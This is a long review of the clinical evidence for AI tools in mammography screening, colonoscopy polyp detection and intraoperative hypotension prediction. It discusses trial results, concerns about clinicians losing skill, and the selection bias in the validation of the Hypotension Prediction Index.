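Interval cancer rates are also not a reliable substitute for death rates. When screening catches a tumour a year before the woman would have felt it, she may live longer, or she may live just as long and only learn of it a year earlier. Modern drugs cure many women whose cancers appear between screening rounds. The old randomised trials of mammography showed that finding cancers early can prevent deaths, and AI looks for cancers in the same kind of images, so some reduction in deaths is plausible. But those trials provide little evidence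 about the extra cancers that only AI-supported reading finds.

### Whether the Swedish result applies elsewhere

MASAI is strong evidence about one programme. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, praised it to Science Media Centre Spain as a large randomised trial in a real screening setting with double reading as the comparison. The investigators acknowledge the main objections. They used one AI product in one country, with one make of mammography machine, and their radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. They recorded no data on ethnicity. The trial was too short to show whether radiologists lose skill when they work with AI for years, a worry that has arisen in colonoscopy.

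Other trials and programmes provide the best answer to the objection about a single product. PRAIM, the main study from routine practice, covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the study, in which 119 radiologists used software from the Berlin company Vara. Some of Vara's staff co-wrote the paper. Germany also uses double reading, and in PRAIM two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software labelled clearly normal examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again.

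Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3 without it. The AI's prompts to take a second look led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of those in the AI group, which suggests that this feature accounts for much of the gain.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, so the examinations read with it may have differed from the rest. The investigators adjusted for who read the mammogram and for the software's rating of it, but could not rule out other differences. They also had no figures for interval cancers. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI about the size of the effect, but it shows that a similar gain is possible with another product and many more radiologists.

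Researchers in Denmark compared screening before and after the introduction of AI, also using Transpara. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The differences may partly reflect other changes in the programme, but their direction agrees with the Swedish and German results.

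The strongest objection to applying MASAI's results to American clinics is that these clinics have no second radiologist to replace. MASAI reduced workload by dropping the second reading for most women, whereas an American clinic following the same rules would have to add a second reading for the tenth of women at highest risk. American radiologists recall many more women, about 9% in Lehman's data against 2% in Sweden, so an AI reader that makes radiologists more cautious would do more harm there than in Sweden. Transpara is cleared in the United States as an aid for radiologists while they read, but MASAI tested it mainly as a way to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

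The closest evidence for single reading is from Korea. In AI-STREAM, a study within the national programme, one radiologist with AI found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. The radiologists read each mammogram first without the software and then with it. Second Look's manufacturer used the same design two decades earlier. Neither study can show how radiologists read once they expect the software's help.

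*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI, AI-STREAM and ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two readers. The pooled detection ratio was 1.13, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.55, but the paper advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. That advice is right, and the separate results are more informative. In Sweden, AI can take over a second radiologist's work without loss, but it is still unknown whether AI improves on one American radiologist in daily practice.

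### Trials under way in the United States and the United Kingdom

The main American trial, PRISM, should help to answer this. The University of California's Los Angeles and Davis campuses lead it, with $16 million from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a research funder that Congress created. The investigators randomly assign mammograms to be read by a radiologist with or without Transpara. Two of the trial's leaders, Diana Miglioretti and Joann Elmore, worked on the registry studies of CAD.

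The British trial, EDITH, is much larger. It began in November 2026 with a budget of £10 million and is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It has 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), and the health service had started recruiting by 4 December (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). England invites women for screening every three years and Sweden every 18 months to two years, so more cancers appear between rounds in England, and the trial has a better chance of showing a difference in these interval cancers. The count of interval cancers among women who join in 2029 will not be complete until 2032.

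## Colonoscopy: polyp detection and the dispute over what it proves

Most cancers of the colon and rectum start as polyps, which are growths on the inner lining of the bowel. The most common precancerous kind is the adenoma. Most adenomas never become cancer, and those that do typically take many years. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the colon, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. The endoscopist usually removes any adenoma on the spot, so colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as detect it.

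*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* reports that endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, and a higher share of tiny or flat ones. Some missed adenomas lie behind folds and never come into view. Others appear on the screen but go unnoticed, and software can help only with these.

The standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. An endoscopist who finds one adenoma and hurries through the rest of the colon scores as well as one who finds four, so researchers often also count adenomas per colonoscopy.

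### How the software marks a polyp

GI Genius, made by Cosmo Artificial Intelligence and sold by Medtronic, was the first product of this kind that the FDA authorised. It sits between the endoscope's video processor and the monitor. A convolutional neural network analyses the video frame by frame, and when it detects a possible polyp, it draws a green box around the spot and plays a short, quiet sound. The endoscopist decides whether the spot is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software does not assess whether a polyp is dangerous.

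Innolitics' *GI Genius* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which describes a laboratory test on 150 recorded colonoscopies containing 338 polyps. The software marked 82% of the polyps before the average expert watching the same video noticed them. It marked about 156 other spots per examination, but only about four of those marks lasted longer than a second. Doctors had already found and removed all 338 polyps during the original examinations, so the test could not show whether the software finds polyps that doctors miss.

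### The Italian trial behind the 2021 grant

Cosmo filed its De Novo request in September 2020 with a randomised trial as the main evidence. The investigators assigned 700 people aged 40 to 80 at three Italian hospitals to a colonoscopy with or without GI Genius. Six endoscopists, all with previous detection rates between 25% and 40%, performed the examinations.

The main analysis in the FDA's summary covers only the 263 people at low risk of cancer, who had come for routine screening or for a check at least three years after their last colonoscopy. The reviewers considered this the harder test because low-risk people have fewer polyps. The trial also met its targets among all 700 participants, so the positive result did not depend on this restriction.

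| Low-risk participants | With GI Genius (136) | Without (127) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma or cancer | 55.1% | 42.0% |
| Adenomas and cancers per colonoscopy | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| At least one adenoma under 5 mm | 42.6% | 33.9% |
| At least one advanced adenoma | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| Share of removed growths that mattered clinically | 62.1% | 65.2% |

The gain of 13 percentage points was statistically significant, but its confidence interval ran from just above zero to 23 points. Advanced adenomas, which measure at least 10 mm or look more dangerous under the microscope, were found in about 10 people with the software and six without, too few to support any conclusion.

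Even so, this was better evidence than the makers of IDx-DR or the early mammography software had offered, because patients were randomly assigned and the software could change what happened to them during the examination. The FDA granted the request in April 2021. It said in its announcement that the software led to more biopsies and slightly more removals of growths that were not adenomas, with no reported injuries.

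The reviewers wrote that the higher detection rate might suggest a lower risk of cancer, but that further trials would have to confirm this. They did not know whether American endoscopists, or endoscopists more skilled or less skilled than those in the trial, would see the same gain. They also worried that doctors might come to rely too much on the software, and required the label to warn of this.

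They argued, less convincingly, that no group of patients was likely to do worse than with ordinary colonoscopy, because the software only assists the endoscopist. That holds only if doctors look just as carefully when they expect help, and radiologists reading mammograms with the older software seem to have looked less carefully.

Since the grant, later versions have needed only a 510(k). The FDA received the application for one new version on 27 April 2026 and decided it on 30 May, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

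### What the randomised trials found

*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials of polyp-detection software, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* gives the same analysis's figures for more serious growths. The table gives the pooled results converted to numbers per 1,000 people.

| Per 1,000 people examined | Without software | With software | Difference |
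|---|---|---|---|
| People with at least one polyp of any kind | 479 | 561 | +82 |
| People with at least one adenoma | 367 | 447 | +80 |
| People with advanced neoplasia (advanced adenoma or cancer) | 115 | 127 | +12 |
| Adenomas found in total | 780 | 980 | +200 |

Some of the trials used a tandem design, in which each patient has two colonoscopies in a row and adenomas found only in the second count as missed by the first. Endoscopists missed 35.3% of adenomas without the software and 16.1% with it.

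These results leave little doubt that the software helps endoscopists find more adenomas in trials. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials and found gains for several products, including relative increases of 15% for GI Genius and 26% for Olympus's ENDO-AID.

The evidence is less consistent for sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, pale polyps that are easy to miss and can become cancerous. The same analysis found that both products probably helped endoscopists find them, but *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites another pooled analysis, of 48 trials, in which no product significantly increased detection of serrated lesions or advanced adenomas.

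### Tiny polyps, unblinded doctors and company money

The most common criticism is that the extra adenomas found with software are mostly tiny. In the pooled trials, software found adenomas in 80 more people per 1,000 but advanced neoplasia in only 12 more. Adenomas of 5 mm or less rarely contain cancer, and few grow into one. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, a study of 17,604 routine examinations, found an adenoma detection rate of 29.5% with software and 27.3% without, but the rates for advanced adenomas were 5.6% with software and 5.7% without.

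Finding more tiny growths also has drawbacks. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, endoscopists using the software removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are almost always harmless. Every removal carries a small risk of bleeding and adds a laboratory bill. The examination took only nine seconds longer with the software.

Patients with more adenomas must also come back sooner. Under American guidelines, someone with no polyps usually returns after ten years, but someone with three or four small adenomas returns after three to five. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a Taiwanese trial of 1,356 people, found that computer assistance significantly increased adenoma detection only among those who had tested positive for blood in the stool. The increase came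 from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent check-ups for these patients.

Another problem, shared by many trials of clinical AI, is that endoscopists always know whether the software is on. They cannot invent adenomas, because pathologists confirm them under the microscope. But they can search harder when the software is on, or less hard when it is off, and either would exaggerate the software's effect.

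The influence of company money is harder to assess. Cosmo's application relied on the Italian trial, and some leading researchers have received fees or equipment from manufacturers. Cesare Hassan, who led one of the main meta-analyses, has declared a consultancy fee and loans of equipment. Yuichi Mori has declared fees from Olympus, yet he co-wrote several of the least favourable studies, including the Polish one on loss of skill, which tested Olympus's product. The best check is a large study that no manufacturer paid for, and the US Veterans Health Administration has now provided one.

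### The veterans' hospitals and the studies that found no gain

Between October 2022 and February 2023, the Veterans Health Administration (VA) installed GI Genius at randomly selected hospitals and clinics and used the others as controls. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports the results of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 control sites. The software therefore added about five percentage points, compared with eight in the pooled trials.

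The VA measured the effect of having the software available, whether or not the endoscopist switched it on. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) reports that about three quarters of the endoscopists who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations. The effect per examination with the software on may therefore have been slightly larger than five points.

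Endoscopists at every level improved by about the same amount, even those who already found adenomas in more than 65% of patients. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, had expected weaker endoscopists to gain most. Of those who started below 40%, 55% reached that rate at sites with the software, compared with 20% at control sites. The control figure shows how much apparent improvement comes from chance, since people who have an unusually poor year tend to do better in the next one.

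The VA had no data on polyp size, so it could not tell whether the extra adenomas were dangerous. Endoscopists at the two groups of sites found cancers at similar rates, and the software did not help them find serrated lesions. The VA still used the results and the survey to justify buying the software for all its sites, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

Many other studies outside specialist centres have found little or no benefit. ReachMD describes a German trial in private practices in which experienced endoscopists examined 914 people and did not find significantly more adenomas with the software. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* reports a randomised trial with no significant increase in adenomas found, although endoscopists using the software found more serrated lesions. GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch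 syndrome, trial finds* describes a third null result, among people with an inherited high risk of bowel cancer who were having check-ups at expert centres.

Trial size explains part of the disagreement. A trial with about 450 people in each group can reliably detect a gain of roughly nine percentage points. If the true gain in ordinary practice is about five points, as in the VA, most trials of that size will fail to detect it, so their null results are compatible with the VA's finding.

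A common explanation is that good endoscopists have little left to gain. The VA's results count against this, since its endoscopists were already finding adenomas in half their patients. Differences in how doctors respond to the software's marks may matter more. Half the VA endoscopists surveyed thought the software gave too many false alarms, and doctors who have learned to ignore the marks will gain little from them.

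Comparisons between periods are the least reliable, because the patients, the equipment and how closely hospitals watch detection rates all change over time. A 2024 meta-analysis of non-randomised studies found no effect of the software on adenoma detection. But the VA study is a better guide than any of these because it used randomly chosen control sites.

### Whether finding more adenomas means fewer cancers

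The argument for using the detection rate as a surrogate endpoint rests on large studies of endoscopists. In the best known, which covered about 315,000 colonoscopies in California, each additional percentage point in an endoscopist's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer for the patient. The FDA's summary of GI Genius also cites a Polish study by Kaminski and colleagues, which followed endoscopists over time and found fewer cancers and fewer deaths among the patients of those who had improved their detection rates.

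If the Californian relationship held for software, the VA's gain of five points would mean about 14% fewer interval cancers. But an endoscopist's detection rate is partly a sign of how carefully they look. Careful endoscopists have high detection rates because they clean the bowel wall, look behind the folds and take their time, which also helps them find the large, flat and serrated growths from which many interval cancers probably arise.

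Detection software increases the number of adenomas found but does not necessarily improve the rest of the examination. It marks small adenomas already on the screen but cannot show what is behind a fold. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter by two British researchers in the journal *Endoscopy*, argues that this could break the link between the detection rate and the risk of cancer. It could also let an endoscopist meet a quality target without looking any more carefully.

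This argument implies that a point gained with software is probably worth less than one gained through better technique. The VA's failure to find more serrated lesions supports this reading. The software may still have some effect on cancer, because a removed adenoma can no longer become malignant and the pooled trials showed a small increase in the detection of advanced neoplasia.

The same letter suggests that the boxes may draw attention to trivial polyps at the expense of serious ones. In a three-year Japanese study, endoscopists found more than twice as many invasive cancers in examinations without the software as in those with it. They also found more adenomas of 10 mm or larger without it.

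This is probably not the right explanation. For it to be right, the software would have had to make experienced doctors miss about half of the invasive cancers, which are usually large and hard to overlook. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and it was not randomised. More likely, patients with suspected tumours were more often examined without the software, and the statistical matching did not fully correct for this. The randomised trials, which do not have this problem, had results in the opposite direction.

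The only large study of interval cancers so far is no better evidence for the software. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) reports an analysis of American health records that compared colonoscopies from 2015–2019 with those from 2022–2025, about 1.6 million in each group. Cancer appeared 6 to 36 months after the examination in 0.21% of the earlier patients and 0.11% of the later ones.

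The researchers compared two periods rather than patients examined with and without AI, and many hospitals did not have the software in the later period. Patients examined after mid-2023 could not yet have been followed for the full 36 months, so some of their cancers had not had time to appear. Adenomas were recorded in only 1.8% of the earlier patients and 3.6% of the later ones, although the true rate in such patients is at least ten times higher. The records evidently miss most adenomas, and the apparent doubling may come from better recording. Muhammad Ali Butt, who led the analysis, said it shows an association in time, not causation.

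### Modelled benefits and conflicting guidelines

Without trials that count cancers, guideline panels have relied on simulations. The simulation behind the BMJ's 2025 guidance estimated that over ten years the software would prevent about 11 cancers and 2 deaths for every 10,000 people screened. About 635 more of them would need closer surveillance, or nearly 60 for each cancer prevented. These figures depend on an assumed rate at which removing the extra adenomas prevents cancer, and that rate is disputed.

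The BMJ Rapid Recommendations panel made a weak recommendation against routine use. It considered the likely benefit very small and uncertain, and thought most patients would not accept the extra colonoscopies for it. The American Gastroenterological Association, which published its guideline in the same year, made no recommendation either way. It accepted that the software helps doctors find more adenomas, but had very little confidence in any estimate of the effect on cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, published later, also finds the certainty too low for a firm recommendation.

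The two panels had much the same evidence and mainly disagreed about what to do when a benefit is small and unproven. The BMJ panel wanted the benefit proven first, because the new technology's drawbacks for patients are fairly certain. The American panel left the choice to doctors and patients. The evidence better supports the BMJ panel's position for screening healthy people, most of whom would never develop bowel cancer.

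The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned in 2019 that endoscopists might lose skill by relying on AI software. Its 2026 curriculum sets out how to train them to use it safely.

### The Polish study of lost skill

The European society's warning was speculative until Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), with data from four Polish centres. The centres had introduced ENDO-AID in late 2021 as part of ACCEPT, a trial that switches the software on or off by date. This allowed the researchers to compare how the same endoscopists performed without the software before and after they began using it on other days.

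The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months afterwards, all performed without it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been doctors for an average of almost 28 years. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

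The fall was limited to ordinary adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same, at about 0.06, and endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that constant help from the software made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less over the screen when the software was on. But three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. If the effect is real, it looks more like a lapse in attention than a loss of ability, and attention might recover faster.

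A second comparison in the paper raises doubts about whether the software was the cause. During the same three months, the endoscopists also performed 734 examinations with the software, and their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before it was introduced. An earlier trial had found that ENDO-AID raises detection by about a fifth, so the rate should have been about 34%. Either the doctors had become so inattentive that the software could not make up for it, or the patients in the later period had fewer adenomas.

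There is good reason to suspect that a change in the patients distorted the comparison. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, and the centres used the free capacity to examine people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possible distortion. They adjusted for age and sex, but had no recorded reason for more than a third of the examinations and did not know how long the doctors had spent inspecting the colon.

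The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's decline could be due to chance. The rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest at the start, as would be expected if some of the early figures were high by luck.

Outside experts raised similar objections. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, told Science Media Centre Spain (*The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025) that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible cause. The study is an early warning that justifies further research, but it falls well short of proof.

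### The Norwegian and Japanese follow-ups

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied the question in Norway with a different design. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without GI Genius, then with it, and then without it again. The outcome was the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which excludes the smaller polyps that make up most of the software's gain in other studies.

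| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found significantly more polyps while they had the software, but the experienced ones did not. Neither group was significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced.

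This is only partly a replication, because the Polish doctors switched between working with and without the software from day to day, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would explain both results, but doctors at a hospital that keeps the software could still be less skilled when it fails and they have to work without it.

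The Norwegian result for trainees is also uncertain. On average, almost two years passed between the start of the study and the trainees' final phase. Trainees would normally improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven did fewer than 30 examinations after the software was removed.

In the Japanese study, endoscopists maintained their detection rates without the software over three years, and those who started with high rates continued to improve. This is reassuring about long-term use, but the same bias in who had the software could also affect these figures.

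Trainees may face a greater risk than experienced doctors, because they could learn to look for green boxes before they learn to look for polyps. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that an editorial published with the VA results warned that the software might hide a trainee's lack of skill until the software was taken away. Pedersen and colleagues instead recommend giving the software to trainees first, because trainees gained most from it. Their trial did not follow anyone who had learned colonoscopy with the software, so it cannot show which view is right.

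ACCEPT is meant to show whether the software prevents cancers and deaths, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*. But the software goes on and off by date, so the same endoscopists examine both groups. If the Polish finding is right, those who have become less attentive without the software will miss more adenomas in the control group. ACCEPT could then show a benefit even if colonoscopy with the software were no better than colonoscopy by doctors who had never used it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same effect has already inflated the gains in earlier trials. The VA avoided this problem by comparing whole sites, and a trial of that kind that also counted cancers would give a clearer answer.

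## The Hypotension Prediction Index: a validation study under challenge

The FDA granted Edwards Lifesciences, an American maker of surgical monitors, its De Novo request for the Hypotension Prediction Index on 16 March 2018, less than a month before it authorised IDx-DR. Edwards had no randomised trial of the index at the time, whereas Cosmo had one for its polyp detector when the FDA authorised it. The index is a number from 0 to 100 that indicates how likely a patient in the operating room is to develop low blood pressure (hypotension) within 15 minutes.

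Anaesthetic drugs lower blood pressure by widening the blood vessels, and bleeding during surgery can lower it further. Anaesthetists watch the mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, and commonly try to keep it at 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) or higher. Patients who spend longer below that level are more likely to have kidney injury or heart damage after surgery, or to die. If low pressure causes these complications, an early warning could help anaesthetists prevent them.

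### The software and the FDA's evidence

A sensor connected to a thin tube in the wrist artery records the shape of each pressure wave. Edwards's researchers searched more than 2.6 million combinations of wave measurements for those that came before hypotension, and kept 23. The index combines these using logistic regression. The monitor updates it every 20 seconds and sounds an alarm when it rises above 85. A second screen helps the anaesthetist work out whether the patient needs fluid, a drug that tightens the vessels or one that strengthens the heartbeat.

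The review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* reports the accuracy figures that Hatib and colleagues published in 2018. Five minutes before a hypotensive event, sensitivity and specificity were both 92%, with an AUC of 0.97. Fifteen minutes before, they were 88% and 87%, with an AUC of 0.95.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software*, relies on two sets of stored recordings. The figures are based on individual moments during surgery, so one patient contributes many.

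| | Edwards's database | University hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 52 | 204 |
| Moments before hypotension | 1,058 | 1,923 |
| Index above 85 at these moments (sensitivity) | 886 (83.7%) | 1,265 (65.8%) |
| Moments without hypotension | 521 | 3,731 |
| Index above 85 at these moments (false alarms) | 1 | 22 |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.9% | 98.3% |

Edwards also tested the software on five pigs and had 15 clinicians try it in a simulated operating room. The reviewers wrote that greater awareness of the risk "may help prevent a hemodynamic deterioration", and saw the main danger as unnecessary fluid or drugs after a false alarm. Under its indication for use, the index is information "for reference only", and clinicians should not base treatment on it alone.

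The FDA (2022) published its formal classification order almost four years later, and wrote that it expected the decision to improve patients' access to "beneficial innovative devices". By then it had cleared a later version by 510(k), and it cleared another in 2023.

### How the choice of comparison cases flattered the index

Two Danish researchers noticed that the published accuracy curve looked too good. At one alarm setting, the index seemed to catch more than 60% of hypotensive events without a single false alarm. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, traced this to the way Hatib and colleagues had picked the moments to compare:

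1. They looked for every period of at least a minute with the pressure below 65 mmHg, and took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier. The pressure at that earlier moment could be anything.
2. For comparison, they looked for 30-minute periods in which the pressure never fell to 75 or below, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension. They took the reading in the middle of each period, so its pressure was always above 75.
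3. They tested how well the index separated these two groups of readings.

Every reading of 75 or below therefore belonged to a patient who was about to become hypotensive. The comparison group excluded patients whose pressure stayed at 70 for an hour and never fell further. An alarm that went off whenever the pressure dropped below 75 would have had a specificity of 100%, without any analysis of the waveform.

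Enevoldsen and Vistisen compare this to removing everyone under 60 from the patients who did not develop hypotension. A model could then predict hypotension for anyone under 60 and always be right. This is related to the spectrum bias discussed for IDx-DR but more extreme, since the missing cases are exactly the ones that are hard to classify.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose researchers examine 200 moments when the pressure is still 65 or above. Hypotension follows 20 of them, and at 14 of these the pressure is already between 65 and 75. Among the other 180 moments, the pressure is between 65 and 75 at 30 and higher at 150. The researchers compare two alarms, one that uses the index and one that goes off whenever the pressure is 75 or lower.

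| Invented figures | Index alarm | Plain pressure alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotensive events caught | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| **Middle range left out** | | |
| False alarms | 1 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Specificity | 99% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 93% | 100% |
| **Middle range restored** | | |
| False alarms | 30 of 180 | 30 of 180 |
| Specificity | 83% | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 32% |

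The alarms work the same way in both halves of the table, and only the comparison cases differ. The example assumes that the real index mostly follows the current pressure. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspected this because the developers had trained the software on readings chosen in the same way, so every training reading below 75 was followed by hypotension. They could not check their suspicion because the formula is proprietary.

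Hatib and colleagues had not reported how well blood pressure itself predicted hypotension. They compared the index with the change in pressure over a few minutes, which is a poor predictor. The FDA's special controls for this type of device do not require a comparison with blood pressure alone either. The decision summary defines a hypotensive event but not a non-hypotensive one, so readers could not have spotted the gap. Its figures have the same pattern of moderate sensitivity and almost perfect specificity, which suggests that Edwards had selected the non-hypotensive readings in a similar way.

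The predictive values in the summary also do not apply to a patient on the operating table, because they depend on the proportion of moments that came before hypotension. In the smaller dataset that proportion was two thirds, and it depended on how many moments of each kind the researchers picked.

Most later validation studies did not settle the matter. Of the eight that Enevoldsen and Vistisen found, three had selected readings as Hatib and colleagues did, and three more showed the same lopsided curve without explaining their selection. One avoided the problem and got an AUC of only 0.768, though from just 77 hypotensive events. Only one study, from 2020, compared the index with the concurrent pressure, and the index performed much better (0.926 against 0.807). Vistisen co-wrote that study. BD, which now owns the product, still lists the study as evidence in its *Acumen HPI software bibliography*.

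In an editorial published with the critique, Wijeysundera and colleagues (2022) considered such accurate prediction possible but unlikely, because blood pressure falls during surgery for many unrelated reasons, including blood loss and the surgeon's handling of organs. They called for new validation studies without the selection bias.

### The developers' reply

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) replied with *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, which reanalysed nine earlier studies covering 2,022 patients and about 4.2 million readings. Five of the 14 authors worked for Edwards, and most of the others had received fees from it.

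They first repeated the original method. Then they took every reading outside a hypotensive episode, whatever the pressure, and checked whether hypotension followed. This second method is closer to what an anaesthetist faces. The table gives the AUCs from patients with a tube in the artery.

| Minutes ahead | Index, original selection | Index, all readings | Mean arterial pressure, all readings |
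|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

The index's AUC stayed above 0.9, so Davies and colleagues concluded that it remains an excellent predictor. The critics had probably overestimated how far the AUC would drop. But specificity for predictions five minutes ahead fell from 95% to 84%, and blood pressure alone did at least as well as the index at every interval. The AUC of 0.807 for pressure in the 2020 study, also led by Davies, now looks like an outlier.

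They defended leaving out readings between 65 and 75 on the grounds that doctors often treat borderline results as uncertain, for instance in blood tests for heart failure. An uncertain zone makes sense for a test result, but here it excluded patients according to how they later fared, which an anaesthetist cannot know in advance.

They also denied that the software had simply learned to reproduce the mean arterial pressure. That pressure is not one of its 23 inputs, and at a pressure of exactly 75 the index ranged from 7 to 98. But these are the extremes among millions of readings, and differences in pressure accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a 2025 review, cites a study of 100 patients in which the rank correlation between the index and the pressure was 0.99, so the index ordered the readings almost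 exactly as the pressure did.

They objected to using blood pressure as the benchmark, arguing that the earlier values of any slowly changing measurement predict its later ones. Heart rate, for example, predicted its own fall below 60 beats a minute with an AUC of 0.973. This explains why blood pressure does so well, but it also means that an AUC of 0.92 is easy to achieve and that the index has to beat it to be worth buying.

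Davies and colleagues' best evidence that the index adds something to blood pressure is a calculation of how many more readings it classifies correctly. The gain was 7.6% when they weighted hypotensive and non-hypotensive readings equally, and 45% when they gave the non-hypotensive readings ten times the weight. The second weighting is hard to justify for a product meant to stop anaesthetists missing hypotension.

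They argued that, in practice, a pressure alarm would lead to overtreatment. Only 18% of readings of 72 mmHg were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes, so treating every such reading would be unnecessary 82% of the time. Dutch researchers applied the same test to the index in *Hypotension prediction index is equally effective* (2024). The positive predictive value was 31.9% for the index alarm and 32.9% for an alarm set at 72 mmHg. They concluded that a pressure alarm at 72 or 73 mmHg could replace the software.

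About two thirds of the index's alarms were therefore false, whereas the product label gave event rates of 93% to 98% for an index above 85. The figure depends on the method of counting. According to *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, 55.6% of alarms were correct in another surgical study, by Rellum and colleagues, but they came only 2.6 minutes before the event. The label also gave short warning times, with a median of four minutes at an index of 85 to 89 and 1.3 minutes at 95 or more.

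In *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) repeat that the selection bias may have made the software learn almost entirely from blood pressure.

### Trials that measured blood pressure

An index that only reflects current blood pressure could still help if it prompts anaesthetists to act sooner. In 2020, Wijnberge and colleagues in Amsterdam published a trial of 60 patients having non-cardiac surgery. In one group, anaesthetists followed a treatment protocol when the index passed 85. In the other, they gave usual care and aimed for a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg. Patients in the index group had shorter and shallower episodes of hypotension.

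In the same year, Maheshwari and colleagues reported a trial of 214 patients with arterial catheters to monitor blood pressure, in which anaesthetists received the index alerts for only one group (Veeva's *Hypotension Prediction Index for Blood Pressure Management* describes the two arms). The amount of hypotension did not differ between the groups. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, the investigators thought that the warnings came too late, the treatment instructions were too complicated, or anaesthetists had ignored the alerts.

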